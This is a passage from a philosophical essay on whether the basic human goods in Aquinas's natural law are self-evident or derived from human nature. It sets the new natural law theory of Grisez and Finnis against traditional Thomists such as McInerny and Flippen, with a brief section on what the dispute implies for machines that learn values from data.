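# Are the basic human goods self-evident or derived from human nature? The natural law dispute and machines that learn values from data

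## Aquinas's text and the two schools that read it

According to natural law ethics, a family of moral theories, some things are good for every human being, whatever their society or tastes, and ordinary human reason can discover what they are. Life, knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. The best-known version comes from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, and most later writers in the tradition either build on his text or argue about what it means.

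Since the 1960s these writers have disagreed about how anyone comes to know the basic human goods, such as knowledge. A child asks why the moon changes shape and is glad to get an answer. Most people who grow up this way come to think that knowledge is worthwhile, and not only because it helps with something else. Perhaps they simply see this after wanting to find things out and sometimes succeeding. Or perhaps the judgment rests on a fact about human nature: human beings are rational animals, who develop fully by using reason to get at the truth, so knowledge is good for them.

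Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle developed the new natural law theory, which holds that people grasp the good directly. Traditional Thomists are followers of Aquinas who hold, in different versions, that ethics rests on knowledge of human nature and its ends. Both sides agree that knowledge is good and that human beings have a nature, but they disagree about whether someone has to know about that nature in order to know about the good.

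### Practical reason, ends and inclinations

Aquinas relies on a distinction between two uses of one mind. Theoretical reason, which Thomists also call speculative reason, is directed to what is the case, such as whether the moon gives off its own light. Practical reason is directed to what is to be done. *The First Principle of Practical Reason* (Grisez 1965), the essay that started the new theory, explains that when someone theorises, the mind must fit facts that are already there, but when someone deliberates, the thing under consideration does not exist yet, and the thinker tries to make the world fit the thought. Grisez gives the example of his own judgment that there should be more work on the foundations of natural law theories, a judgment that directs people to do the work rather than describing it.

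An end is whatever something acts for or tends toward. Human beings are usually aware of their ends, but Aquinas thinks that everything active has an end, whether or not it is aware of one. Grisez's example is a spoonful of sugar held over hot coffee. The sugar is already soluble, although we can't explain solubility without mentioning dissolving. A precept is a directive of reason of the form "this is to be done". Since Aquinas treats law as a work of reason, a precept in his sense need not be an order from anyone.

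A natural inclination is a tendency that belongs to human beings as such, for example to stay alive or to find things out. The English word suggests a felt urge, but Aquinas means something broader. Elsewhere in the same discussion he says that everything is inclined to the activity that suits its form, as fire is inclined to give warmth. An observer could work out such an inclination from outside, as with the habits of a plant. But people also feel many of their own inclinations, such as curiosity, from within, and much of the later argument depends on which of these two ways of knowing an inclination Aquinas had in mind.

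### Question 94, article 2

The disputed passage is the second article of question 94, *The Natural Law*, in the part of Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* cited as I-II. There he asks whether the natural law contains many precepts or only one. Aquinas usually returned to the same subjects many times, but this article has no parallel elsewhere in his work, as McInerny (1980) remarks in *The Principles of Natural Law*, so interpreters have only about a page to work from.

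Aquinas says that the precepts of natural law are to practical reason what the first principles of demonstration are to theoretical reason. First principles are the starting points that a science such as geometry uses without proving, for instance that a whole is greater than its part. Both kinds of principle are *per se nota*, or self-evident, in the technical sense that a person knows them to be true by understanding their terms, without a proof from other truths.

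He then looks for an order among the things that everyone grasps. Being comes first, because whoever grasps anything grasps it as something that is. The first indemonstrable principle, that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at the same time, rests on the notions of being and non-being. Aquinas says that all other principles are founded on this principle of non-contradiction. It works as a condition that all thinking has to meet. "Founded on" cannot mean "deduced from", since nobody could deduce geometry from this principle alone. Grisez points out that it hardly ever serves as a premise, except in arguments that reduce an opponent's view to absurdity.

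Aquinas holds that good has the same place in practical reason that being has in thought generally. Every agent acts for an end, he argues, and an end has the character of a good, so anyone deciding what to do must think of their aim as good in some respect. He describes the notion of good as "what all things desire", and he bases the first precept on it, that good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided.

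The older Dominican translation, which appears on the CCEL website under the heading *Whether the natural law contains several precepts, or only one?*, makes this step harder to follow. In it, the first principle of practical reason seems to be the statement that good is what all things seek. Grisez objects in a note that the Latin grammar does not permit this reading. The statement explains the word "good", and the first principle is the precept that ​follows. This matters for the larger dispute because the explanation is descriptive, while the precept directs action.

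All the other precepts rest on the first one in the same way, and they concern whatever practical reason naturally apprehends as a human good. To say what those goods are, Aquinas turns to the inclinations, which he arranges on three levels:

- Human beings share with all substances an inclination to go on existing. Whatever preserves human life, or wards off threats to it, therefore belongs to the natural law.
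- They share with other animals an inclination to the union of male and female and to the rearing of offspring.
- They have an inclination of their own, as rational beings, to know the truth about God and to live in society. Under this heading come precepts to avoid ignorance and not to offend the people one has to live with.

Two articles later, Aquinas limits his claim. He says that the most general principles hold for everyone and are known to everyone, but that the more particular rules people draw from them hold only in most cases. For example, one ought to return what another person has left for safekeeping, but not if the owner means to use it against one's country. People can also be ignorant of the particular rules. Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong in banditry, and he attributes such ignorance to passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition.

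### Two readings of one sentence

Aquinas's readers disagree about a sentence he writes just before he lists the three levels. He argues that because good has the character of an end, "reason naturally apprehends" the objects of natural human inclination as good and hence as things to be pursued. He links inclination to goodness here but does not explain how a person gets from one to the other.

Some readers take it to describe an inference. An inquirer studies human nature, establishes what human beings tend toward by nature, and concludes that those things are good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002), in its 2025 revision, calls this derivationism. Several features of the article favour this reading. Aquinas writes "it follows", says that the order of the precepts corresponds to the order of the inclinations, and sorts the inclinations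 by layers of human nature. One of the objections he considers starts from the premise that natural law follows upon the nature of man, and his reply does not dispute that premise.

Others emphasize "naturally apprehends". On their reading, the inclinations supply experience, and when a person considers what to do in light of it, reason understands the objects of the inclinations as goods without inferring this from anything. The encyclopedia calls this view inclinationism. In a passage McInerny quotes, Finnis says that a person grasps, in one act of understanding, that the object of an inclination is an instance of a general form of good. The person does not first judge that everybody has an inclination to find things out and then infer that knowledge is a good to be pursued. Grisez adds that reason adopts the objects of the inclinations because it has to direct action toward some end and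 these are the ends toward which human beings are able to act, rather than simply deferring to nature.

Grisez reads Aquinas's "it follows" as part of a clarification of notions, not as a proof. He admits that the text is circular here, since Aquinas has already explained end in terms of good and now explains good in terms of end, but he thinks the circle is harmless because Aquinas isn't trying to prove anything at this point.

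The new theorists seem to have the stronger textual case on the narrow question of whether the particular precepts are conclusions. Aquinas speaks of precepts in the plural from his opening comparison onward and says they are self-evident. He also holds that everyone knows them, yet as the encyclopedia concedes, most people have never worked through a metaphysical argument about human nature, and many never could. McInerny agrees on this point. In his summary of the article, he calls the precepts "not derived", and he allows that "naturally" may refer to how the mind apprehends the goods, to the immediacy of the judgment that they are to be pursued, or to both.

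McInerny's disagreement is about a different point, and it shows that the two schools do not correspond exactly to the two readings. He explains the human good by the kind of agent a human being is. Man is a rational agent, so the perfection of rational activity is man's end, and goods that people share with animals, such as sex and self-preservation, become parts of the human good insofar as people pursue them rationally. He also treats the order of the inclinations as a real ranking, which the text supports. Finnis rejects the ranking and says that ethical reflection should set Aquinas's threefold order aside as "an irrelevant schematization", which openly departs from the article. The wording of article 2 does not settle whether a person can understand "knowledge is a human good" without already having some grasp of what a human being is.

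### The textbook method

Grisez wrote his essay against an account of natural law that many of Aquinas's admirers and critics had taken to be Aquinas's own, rather than against McInerny's kind of Thomism. On this account, a person finds in conscience a command, "Do good and avoid evil", as if God had written it there. The person then compares a kind of action, such as stealing, with human nature, finds that it does not fit, and concludes that it is evil. The person deduces "Avoid stealing" from "Avoid evil" and "Stealing is evil", and derives the rest of morality in the same way. Grisez says that his summary does not represent any single author, but he refers readers to *Man as Man*, a textbook by the Jesuit Thomas Higgins, for a full presentation along these lines. He finds much of the same outlook in Francisco Suárez, the Spanish philosopher who died in 1617. For Suárez, acts are good or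 bad depending on whether they agree with human nature, and the obligation to do or avoid them comes from the will of God.

Grisez objects that the command leaves out the word "pursued", an omission he thinks reveals the mistake. Someone who pursues a good has an end in view, such as health or knowledge, that is distinct from the act that serves it. A wrongful act can save a life, and the life saved is still a human good. If "good" in the first principle meant only "morally good action", he argues, the principle would require people to act well but give them no basis for working out what acting well is. It would also fail to cover wrongdoers, who reason about what to do like everyone else and, Grisez says, act for some human good while violating a more adequate one.

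He also denies that the first principle is a command, because a command carries the force of somebody's will, whereas a precept only directs. He thinks the textbook's appeal to human nature fails because the fact that an act agrees with human nature does not by itself imply that anyone is to perform it. Kai Nielsen, a critic of natural law, had made the same objection, though he thinks Nielsen mistook the textbook's view for Aquinas's. He also rejects Nielsen's own view that a decision is what makes reasoning practical, because it would ultimately leave human action without a rational basis.

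McInerny calls the textbook account a caricature but does not deny that it circulated. The traditional Thomists, then, are not defending that account. They object that Grisez, in rejecting it, separated practical reason from knowledge of the world far more sharply than Aquinas did.

### The lists of goods

If people grasp the goods directly, it should be possible to say what they are. *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (Grisez, Boyle and Finnis, 1987), a joint restatement of the theory, describes how to find them by taking an action and repeatedly asking why. Someone might enter a contest to win a prize. Winning is a reason to act, but it needs a further reason, such as what the winner could do with the prize. The questions have to stop somewhere, since people do finish deliberating and act. They stop at a basic good, which gives a reason to act without needing a further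 reason.

Finnis listed seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). The 1987 paper also has seven, but the lists differ. Each row of the table below shows related goods from the two lists, and a semicolon separates two goods that are distinct items on the same list.

| Finnis, 1980 | Grisez and colleagues, 1987 |
|---|---|
| Life | Life, including its transmission, with health and safety |
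| Knowledge; aesthetic experience | Knowledge and aesthetic experience |
| Play | Some degree of excellence in work and play |
| Sociability, or friendship | Harmony with other people, as in peace, neighbourliness and friendship |
| Practical reasonableness | Inner peace, where feelings agree with each other and with one's judgments and choices; harmony among one's judgments, choices and behaviour |
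| Religion | Peace with God, the gods or some other more-than-human source of meaning and value |

The later list, unlike the earlier one, divides the goods into two kinds. Life, knowledge and skilled performance are "substantive" goods, and people have some share in them before they choose anything, as a healthy infant does. The four kinds of harmony are "reflexive" goods, because choosing is part of having them. For example, nobody can be a friend without having decided to be one.

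The lists kept changing. Tollefsen's 2012 survey, *The New Natural Law Theory*, counts marriage as a basic good distinct from friendship. Other natural law theorists have their own lists, and Timothy Chappell's includes pleasure and the avoidance of pain, which the 1987 paper explicitly rules out as a basic good. This much revision raises the question of whether everyone grasps these goods directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that disagreement is to be expected, because putting into words what people implicitly know is a separate and harder task. That is a fair answer to disputes over whether to count beauty together with knowledge, but it is less convincing for pleasure or marriage, where the dispute is over whether either is a basic good at all.

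### The dispute since 1965

Grisez's essay appeared in 1965 in a specialist journal, the *Natural Law Forum*, and reached more philosophers when Anthony Kenny reprinted it in an anthology on Aquinas. Finnis's 1980 book adopted its approach and brought it to legal theorists. In *The Return of the Natural Law*, Gregg (2025) credits the book with reviving natural law in legal theory.

McInerny read his criticism to the Natural Law Institute at Notre Dame in April 1980. He objected to the sharp division between fact and value, and to the claims that the first principles of practical reason are not yet moral principles and that no basic good ranks above another. Finnis and Grisez published a joint reply in 1981. The 1987 restatement took account of the criticisms made by then. That same year, Russell Hittinger published a book-length attack, *A Critique of the New Natural Law Theory*, which mainly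 argues that a theory of natural law must treat nature itself as in some way normative. Grisez published a critique of the book in return, for which he had made extensive notes while reading it, according to Catholic Bridge's *Explanations and Defenses of the Natural Law Theory*.

Grant's *The Naturalistic Fallacy and Natural Law Methodology* puts Finnis, Grisez and Robert George in one contemporary camp and Hittinger, McInerny, Henry Veatch and Anthony Lisska in the other. He notes that each camp considers itself the true heir of Aquinas. The argument has continued beyond its first generation. In 2025 Melissa Moschella, a philosopher at Notre Dame, published *Ethics, Politics, and Natural Law*, an introduction to the new theory for general readers. Gregg reports that she came to the theory slowly, partly because she had read its critics and partly because the language of some of its main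 texts put her off.

### Why the dispute matters for value learning

Value learning is any method by which a machine estimates what people value, or should value, from their actions, choices or writing. Some methods infer people's aims from their behaviour, and others start from what people have written. Both begin with facts about human beings, and natural lawyers disagree about what such facts can establish. If the goods follow from human nature, then evidence about how people live is the right kind of evidence, but the machine also needs a sound account of which tendencies belong to that nature and fulfil it. If Grisez and Finnis are right, no list of human tendencies, however complete, implies that anything is to be pursued. People who want to know things come to see that knowledge is good through an act of practical understanding, and a machine would have to perform that act itself or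 rely on the reports of people who have. Neither school would let the machine simply count what people pursue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, human beings chase power and prestige at least as steadily as they seek beauty or theoretical knowledge, and power and prestige are not on the natural lawyers' lists.

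## What it means to say a basic good is self-evident

Grisez and Finnis call the statement "knowledge is a good to be pursued" self-evident in a technical sense that comes from Aristotle's account of proof. The term concerns how the parts of a statement are connected, and it does not imply that the statement is too obvious to discuss.

On that account, a proof joins two terms by means of a third. For example, whales breathe air because whales are mammals and mammals breathe air. "Mammal" is what logicians call the middle term. It occurs in both premises but not in the conclusion, and it gives the reason the conclusion is true. A statement is self-evident if no middle term links its subject to its predicate, so that anyone who understands both terms can see that they belong together. Grisez and colleagues define the phrase this way in their 1987 paper, and McInerny gives nearly the same definition,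 so the two schools at least start from a common meaning.

Practical statements can have middle terms too. For example, a patient is to take a medicine because it restores health, and health is to be pursued. But if health is a basic good, no middle term links "health" to "to be pursued".

Grisez and colleagues deny that the first precept of natural law serves as a premise in arguments such as "health is a good, good is to be pursued, so health is to be pursued". They think the precept rules out pointlessness, as the principle of non-contradiction rules out incoherence. People sometimes keep deliberating about what they might have done when nothing can come of it, or keep up a habit that no longer benefits them. The precept requires them to stop or to find some benefit worth acting for, but it does not specify what the benefits are. The principles about particular goods specify them, and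 these principles do serve as premises, in arguments such as "this good is to be realised, this action will probably realise it, so this action is to be done".

### Rust and angels

Grisez's 1965 essay separates two aspects of self-evidence: the objective aspect is that the principle has no middle term through which it could be derived, and the subjective aspect is that a person recognises this. That recognition requires understanding the principle's terms. Grisez thinks both aspects matter, because an underivable principle is no use as a starting point to someone who keeps looking for its proof.

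Grisez's example is "Rust is an oxide." Aquinas says that the predicate of a self-evident statement belongs to the *ratio* of its subject, and Grisez translates *ratio* as "intelligibility". The intelligibility of rust is roughly everything the word "rust" would mean to someone who fully knew what rust is, so it can include much more than a speaker has in mind. A child may use the word correctly and know that rust occurs on metal without knowing that it contains oxygen. Grisez says that this child has grasped one self-evident truth about rust and missed another. But the intelligibility of rust does not include every fact about it, such as the fact that there is some on the left rear fender of Grisez's car.

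The example shows that people can discover a self-evident truth only after a good deal of work. Chemists found out by experiment that rust is an oxide, and they surely made inferences along the way. Grisez must mean that the experiments taught people what rust is, and that once they knew this, there was no further reason why rust is an oxide. That view is defensible, but it makes the example awkward for the new theory. If people can need a long investigation to grasp a self-evident truth about rust, a traditional Thomist may ask why they cannot also need some knowledge of human nature to grasp a self-evident truth about life or knowledge.

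Aquinas also distinguishes what is self-evident to everyone from what is self-evident only to the learned. Everyone understands "whole" and "part", so everyone can see that a whole is greater than its part. His example of the second kind is that an angel does not occupy a place by filling it up, which is evident only to someone who understands that angels have no bodies. He says "Man is rational" is self-evident in itself, but not to someone who doesn't know what man is.

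When somebody denies a basic good, Grisez mostly refuses to use this distinction to reply that the good is self-evident in itself and the doubter simply hasn't understood it. He thinks Aquinas draws the distinction to clarify what "self-evident" means, and then discusses principles that everyone can grasp. The exceptions Grisez mentions concern God. A person may not know that God should be loved above all, because human beings don't grasp God in a way that makes the grounds for loving him evident to everybody. The 1987 list of goods may avoid this difficulty by including the broader good of harmony with some more-than-human source of meaning and value, which people can want before they have settled whether God exists.

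### Tautologies, innate beliefs and strong feelings

According to Grisez, when Aquinas calls a statement self-evident, he does not mean that it is just true by definition. Grisez's example of a statement that is true by definition is "Stealing is wrong", where "stealing" means the unjust taking of another person's property. Such a statement gives little guidance, since it leaves open which takings are unjust. "Knowledge is a good to be pursued" is not true by definition in this way, because a dictionary entry for "knowledge" need not mention pursuing it.

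Grisez thinks Aquinas's idea of self-evidence fits neither side of the usual modern division between truths that depend only on meanings and truths that report contingent facts. Aquinas assumes that the things people experience have some necessity of their own, which the mind can come to understand. Someone who doesn't share this substantial assumption will find it hard to see how self-evidence could be anything other than a matter of definition or a strong hunch.

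Self-evident does not mean innate either. A newborn has never asked a question or received an answer, so it does not understand what knowledge is and cannot see that knowledge is good. Grisez and colleagues also deny that the practical principles are intuitions, meaning insights without data. The data for these principles include people's own inclinations, as they experience them.

Self-evidence also doesn't depend on strong feeling. People feel certain of falsehoods, and most feel nothing in particular about the truths of arithmetic. A better comparison is with the rules of sound inquiry, such as the rule that an explanation must not contradict the data it is meant to explain. It is hard to see how anyone could prove this rule without relying on it. A scientist can follow it for years without putting it into words, and she may have to apply it even when she feels certain of a favourite theory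 that it counts against. The new theorists think that "knowledge is to be pursued" has a similar role in thinking about what to do.

Universal agreement would not show that a good is self-evident either. Everybody might believe out of habit that knowledge is good, or believe it because they all need to know where to find food. The fact that everybody wants something also does not show that it is worth having.

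### From "is" to "is to be pursued"

None of this shows that the statement about knowledge really lacks a middle term. A traditional Thomist could propose one: knowledge perfects a rational nature, and whatever perfects a thing's nature is good for it and to be pursued. Grisez and colleagues argue that no proposal of this kind can work if it starts only from facts. They state the argument in a few lines of the 1987 paper, and its steps are as follows:

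1. Sound reasoning does not put into a conclusion anything that is missing from the premises.
2. Theoretical statements say what is the case, and none of them says that anything is to be pursued.
3. So no set of purely theoretical premises yields a practical conclusion.
4. Principles and conclusions are propositions, and the relation between them is a logical one.
5. So the first practical principles are neither theoretical truths about human nature nor conclusions from such truths.

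They allow one kind of exception. The premise "This is the act an honest person would do" looks like a plain description, but it implies that the act ought to be done. The inference works because the premise describes something that already embodies a moral norm. Nobody can pick out honest people without some standard of honesty.

The principle that reasoning adds nothing new needs qualifying. In standard logic, "It is raining" entails "It is raining or everyone ought to carry an umbrella", which contains an "ought" that the premise lacked. But any statement could follow the "or", and the conclusion gives nobody a reason to carry an umbrella. The principle still holds if it means that deduction cannot introduce an "ought" that gives someone a reason to act.

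It also applies only to deduction. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever reaches a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, and someone might similarly treat facts about human nature as evidence for the goods without claiming to deduce them. But the doctor relies on known links between fevers and infections. A person who reasons from human tendencies to human goods needs a similar link, and would have to explain how anyone knows that it holds.

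Brian Johnstone, a Redemptorist theologian who criticised Grisez in 1986, objected to treating the matter as one of logic. He suggested that the "ought" comes from a person's awareness of being drawn to a real good, not from a proposition, and that the statement "X is good" expresses that awareness. Grisez (1988) replied in *The Structures of Practical Reason*. He granted that there may be more to the matter than logic, but insisted that practical conclusions state what is to be, so their principles must too.

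Grisez also asks what kind of attraction Johnstone has in mind. If it is an attraction of the will, the intellect must already have understood something as good, because the will responds only to what the intellect proposes. Awareness of that response therefore cannot be anyone's first knowledge of the good. If Johnstone means an appetite like hunger, Grisez agrees that people are aware of it before they reason about what to do, and that this awareness helps them arrive at the principles. But a statement about hunger is still only a statement of fact. It seems that Johnstone explains how people come to care about a good, while Grisez asks what could justify a conclusion about it, and that Grisez is right on that narrower question.

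The argument depends mostly on the claim that theoretical statements are never about what is to be pursued. But ordinary descriptions of living things often include needs. A gardener may say that a seedling needs water, must have it, or ought to have it, and these seem to be facts about the seedling, which is growing toward maturity and can't reach it without water. If human beings have ends by nature, perhaps a description of those ends also implies statements about what human beings ought to have, without a leap from one kind of statement to another. Henry Veatch based a derivation on an idea of this kind.

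The new theorists can accept everything in the seedling case. A weed ought to have water in the same sense, and a gardener who knows this pulls it up anyway, so an "ought" of need does not by itself direct anyone to supply what is needed. It is less clear that this holds when the needs are one's own. "This would complete me as a human being, but why pursue it?" is a much stranger question than "Why water a weed?" A traditional Thomist will say this is because a thing's completion just is its good. A new theorist will say that anyone who talks about being "completed" has already understood what completes them as worth pursuing, much as anyone who can recognise an honest person already has a standard of honesty.

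The exception for honesty therefore matters more than its brief mention in the 1987 paper suggests. Both schools can agree that an "ought" follows from a description of human nature that embodies a norm, but they disagree about how the norm got there. The logical argument shows that the description must contain a norm for the "ought" to follow, but it doesn't show that theoretical reason could never have found that norm.

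### Practical truth

Grisez and colleagues hold that a practical principle is true by anticipating a fulfilment that people can reach by acting on it, and by directing them toward that fulfilment. A theoretical statement is true by conforming to a reality, actual or possible, that is prior to it, but a practical principle does not report facts and so has no such reality to conform to.

One objection they consider is that "true" can only mean agreement with the facts. They reply that nobody can replace "is to be" with "is" everywhere, and that a philosopher who tries to reduce practical knowledge to theoretical knowledge must be thinking, practically, that the reduction is to be carried out. The reply is neat, but it shows only that the philosopher has a practical thought. It doesn't explain what it would mean for that thought to be true.

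A more careful critic might accept the account for particular judgments, such as "I am to see a doctor", but say that the first principles are true because they match the possibilities that human nature opens up. Grisez and colleagues answer that a particular judgment gets its power to direct action from its principles, so the principles must have that power too. This repeats the argument about "is" and "is to be", and it will not persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced by it.

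Grisez and colleagues think that people discover their fulfilment by acting on principles they did not choose. This is their answer to a dilemma, which says that people must either know their possible fulfilment theoretically in advance or invent it. They reject both options, and inventing it is absurd because human beings cannot flourish as just anything. A curious child who sees that it is good to know things has no idea how much there is to know, or what knowing it will be like. An engaged couple can't predict what their friendship will become over years of marriage. The child and the couple learn what the fulfilment is as it develops, and theoretical knowledge of human fulfilment grows only as people achieve it.

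Johnstone had taken Grisez to mean that practical reason is true when it agrees with its own inner requirements. Grisez rejected this, saying it sounded like Kantian formalism. He said the first principles have to match possible human fulfilment, insofar as people can bring it about by acting. He allowed that human nature, with its capacities and inclinations, is part of what makes that fulfilment possible.

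We can test the account by asking what would make a practical principle false. A government could act on the principle "Ignorance is to be pursued" by closing the schools and burning the libraries, and the result would agree with the directive. Practical truth must therefore require more than agreement between directive and result. The new theorists say that the action must also lead to human fulfilment, and ignorance fulfils nobody. But then fulfilment is what separates true principles from false ones, and a traditional Thomist will say that what fulfils human beings is a fact about human beings. A new theorist can answer that people first learn what fulfils them by grasping the practical principles. That answer is consistent, but it means that the account of practical truth can't be used as an independent check on which principles are true.

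### McInerny on fact and value

In his 1980 book, Finnis wrote that natural law theorists have not shown how to derive ethical norms from facts and do not need to. McInerny criticized Grisez's insistence on the division between fact and value as having "a certain dated charm". He took Grisez to be suggesting that there is something illicit in going from "Wheaties are good for you" to "You ought to eat Wheaties".

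McInerny then gives the example of concluding that Joe ought to go on a diet because he weighs 250 pounds. A defender of the division between fact and value would say that this step depends on an unstated premise, that it is not healthy to be overweight, which is already about value. McInerny is not sure how much this settles. If somebody replied "Who wants to be healthy?", we might find it odd, but he asks whether we would say that there had been a fallacy. He suspects that the concern about passing from fact to value is a symptom of "over-fastidiousness". He also quotes the philosopher Philip Devine's observation that statements such as "tuberculosis is a disease" do not fit comfortably on either side of the division.

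Joe's case seems mostly to support Grisez. Joe's weight supports no conclusion without a premise about health, since a sumo wrestler might weigh the same and have good reason to stay that way. It is less clear whether "not healthy" is a description of Joe's condition or a directive to change it. In ordinary speech it is probably both, which is why "disease" is hard to classify. But if it is both, Joe's case is not an example of deriving a directive from a description alone.

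"Knowledge is good for man" is a better case for McInerny. He asks whether it entails that men ought to pursue knowledge. He reports that Grisez and Finnis often treat the statement as a metaphysical truth unrelated to practical judgments, but he thinks the precept rests on it. On his reading of Aquinas, to call something good is to present it as completing or perfecting whoever seeks it. A person who understands that knowledge is good for man therefore already understands it as an end, and needs no further step to get from the statement to the precept.

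A new natural law theorist can ask McInerny whether the sentence means that acquiring knowledge develops a human capacity or that knowledge is worth pursuing. The first reading leaves open whether to develop the capacity, since human beings also have a capacity for deceit. On the second reading, the sentence is already a practical truth, and the precept merely restates it. McInerny would presumably refuse to choose, because he thinks a single notion of good covers both. The logical argument does not refute him, since it allows an "ought" to follow from a premise that embodies a norm. But he still has to explain how a person can tell, without already knowing what is worth doing, which capacities complete a human being when developed.

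McInerny also thinks that Grisez draws the line between theoretical and practical reason in the wrong place. Aquinas has three tests of how practical a piece of thinking is: whether it is about something people can make or do, whether they consider it as something to make or do, and whether they intend to act. A factual statement about a house meets the first test because people build houses, so it is slightly practical even though it is worded like any other description. McInerny says Grisez tends to restrict practical discourse to precepts of the form "this is to be done". The criticism is fair as a point about Aquinas's vocabulary, but it gives little support to the view that the basic goods are derived from human nature, because a person can know everything about how houses stand up and have no reason to build one.

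Finnis and Grisez (1981), in *The Basic Principles of Natural Law*, replied that McInerny had misunderstood their theories and had judged their reading of Aquinas by his own, which he assumed without argument to be correct. They also complained that he mixed philosophical and historical criticism in a way that clarified neither. When Johnstone later cited McInerny among those who questioned a rigid distinction between "is" and "ought", Grisez referred Johnstone to this reply and added that logic is rigid and that Aquinas and Hume agree about what it forbids.

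Some of the complaint is justified. McInerny describes a view on which knowledge of the world is irrelevant to practical reason, but Grisez had written in 1965 that it would be a mistake to think practical knowledge independent of experience. McInerny also tends to object to claims because Aquinas did not hold them, which counts against them only as interpretations of Aquinas. His question about "knowledge is good for man" is philosophical, however, and remains a good one even if he was wrong about what Grisez and Finnis believed. The reply evidently did not persuade him, since according to Catholic Bridge he repeated some of the same criticisms in a 1982 book.

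### How much can lie behind a self-evident principle

Some defenders of the traditional view grant that the precepts are self-evident but argue that this rules out much less than the new theorists suppose. They cite Aquinas's example of the angel, in which a person has to know that angels have no bodies to see that an angel does not fill a place. Aquinas argues elsewhere that angels have no bodies, from premises about the order of the universe and the nature of intellect, and people in his day disputed it. Yet he calls the statement about place self-evident to those who know. So "self-evident" seems to describe how the terms connect once a person understands them, however much reasoning that understanding took. "Human life is to be preserved" could then be self-evident even if people know through theoretical reason that life is good for them. On this view, the new theorists wrongly infer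 from the absence of a proof that the precepts do not depend on theoretical knowledge.

This reading seems right as an account of the phrase, since the definition excludes only a middle term, and Grisez's own example of rust works the same way. The reading is less convincing as an account of the precepts. Aquinas says the statement about angels is evident only to the learned, then turns to things everyone grasps, so any knowledge of human nature behind the precepts would have to be knowledge everyone has.

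A middle term also comes back if a person first knows that life is good and then applies the rule that good is to be pursued. "Good" then links "life" to "to be pursued" just as "mammal" linked whales to breathing air. A traditional Thomist can reply that the person makes no inference, because they understand life as a good in understanding what life is. But then the two schools have to argue about whether that understanding is theoretical or practical.

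Grisez had this argument with Douglas Flippen, who defended the theoretical side in 1986. Flippen reasoned that people can choose and produce the means to the ends of human life, so knowledge of means is practical. But he held that nature sets the ends, and that knowledge of something people cannot make or do is theoretical, even if they want that knowledge for a practical purpose.

In *Natural Law and Natural Inclinations*, Grisez answered Flippen almost line by line from question 94, article 2. He argued that because the precepts are self-evident, they cannot be derived from knowledge of human nature. He also pointed out that, for Aquinas, practical reason naturally grasps the human goods, and he argued from the context that these goods are ends. The appeal to self-evidence is open to the objection about angels. Aquinas's statement that practical reason grasps the goods is much harder for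 Flippen to explain, because he holds that any consideration of naturally given ends is theoretical.

Grisez also had to answer the point that people do not make their own ends. He replied that the same end can be considered in two ways. People cannot produce an end considered simply as something nature has given, and a theoretical study of human nature could properly include truths about which activities would perfect human beings. But an end considered as a good to be realised, protected or shared in is something people bring about by acting. He argued that an end causes an action by motivating someone, and that it can motivate a rational agent as such only if reason presents it as something to act for. In theological terms, God directs other things to their ends through their natures, and directs human beings through practical reason, which is part of their nature.

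Flippen also held that reason becomes practical only after the will has desired something. Grisez answered that the will cannot desire an end that the intellect has not yet proposed to it. He traced one piece of Flippen's evidence to a misleading translation of Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle. The English has "the object desired", but the Latin word means what a person can desire, so the passage does not imply that the will has already acted. This removes one textual support for Flippen's view, but it doesn't show that a person could grasp life or knowledge as a good with no theoretical understanding of what either is, and Grisez did not claim that it did.

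### Disagreement about a good

A principle can be self-evident even if somebody rejects the sentence that expresses it. A person who denies that knowledge is a basic good may only mean that some truths, such as the number of bricks in his house, are hardly worth knowing. The new theorists would not disagree, since they do not claim that every truth is equally worth knowing or that everyone ought to be studying at this moment. Other people may lack the relevant experience, or may hold a philosophical theory that implies truth is merely useful, yet spend their evenings reading history for no further purpose.

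These explanations cannot cover every case. An adult might have often satisfied her curiosity, distinguish useful knowledge from the rest, and still sincerely see no point in knowing anything for its own sake. Her case is some evidence against the claim that the good of knowledge is self-evident to everyone, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it is self-evident in itself, since she may still be missing something. But if defenders tell every such person that she has not understood, nothing could count against their view. They need some sign of understanding other than agreement, such as whether she can make sense of people who devote their lives to research that has no use.

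The dispute over pleasure is different, because nobody thinks either side misunderstands what pleasure is. Grisez and colleagues say that pleasure moves people to act without giving them a reason, and that enjoyment is only one part of a basic good. Yet "because I enjoy it" seems to end a series of why-questions about as well as "because I wanted to know" does. They may be right, but they have to argue for their view, and they say themselves that defending the list is a theoretical project. Even if "knowledge is to be pursued" is self-evident, "these seven goods and no others are basic" may not be.

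Grisez and McInerny agree that knowledge is good, so their dispute over what this judgment depends on is no evidence against the judgment itself. The dispute is more of a problem for the subjective aspect of self-evidence, which requires a person to recognise that the principle is underivable. Suárez and the textbook writers understood the word "knowledge" perfectly well, yet they tried to base natural law on agreement with human nature. Grisez could say that their understanding was inadequate, but that is hard to believe of people who spent their lives studying. It is more plausible that the recognition can be implicit. A child who learns why the moon changes shape does not ask for a proof that this was worth finding out. A Jesuit professor can likewise pursue knowledge for most of his day without asking for such a proof, even if he tries to derive the good of knowledge from human nature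 when he writes about natural law.

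## What experience and evidence contribute if the goods are not inferred

Grisez and colleagues deny that the first practical principles are insights without data, and they think facts about human beings have a lot to do with our judgment that knowledge is good. If people do not infer that judgment from such facts, the denial makes sense only if a fact can contribute to a judgment in some way other than as a premise.

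People want answers to questions that make no difference to their safety or comfort, and this fact can be used in three ways. It can be material for an insight, because someone who has wondered about things and found them out can come to understand that knowledge is worth having. It can be a premise in a proof that whatever human beings naturally want is good for them, that they naturally want knowledge, and that knowledge is therefore good for them. It can also be part of a dialectical defense, which supports a principle indirectly by showing the difficulties of denying it. For example, a philosopher might tell a doubter that it is hard to make sense of how people spend their time if they value knowledge only as a tool. The new theorists accept facts about human inclinations as material for insight and as dialectical support, and object only to the proof.

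Anyone can use the fact that people are curious in a proof or a defense. Somebody who had never been curious could learn it from a psychology textbook and argue from it as well as anyone. But without the experience of curiosity, she would lack the material for the insight that knowledge is good.

### From curiosity to the good of knowledge

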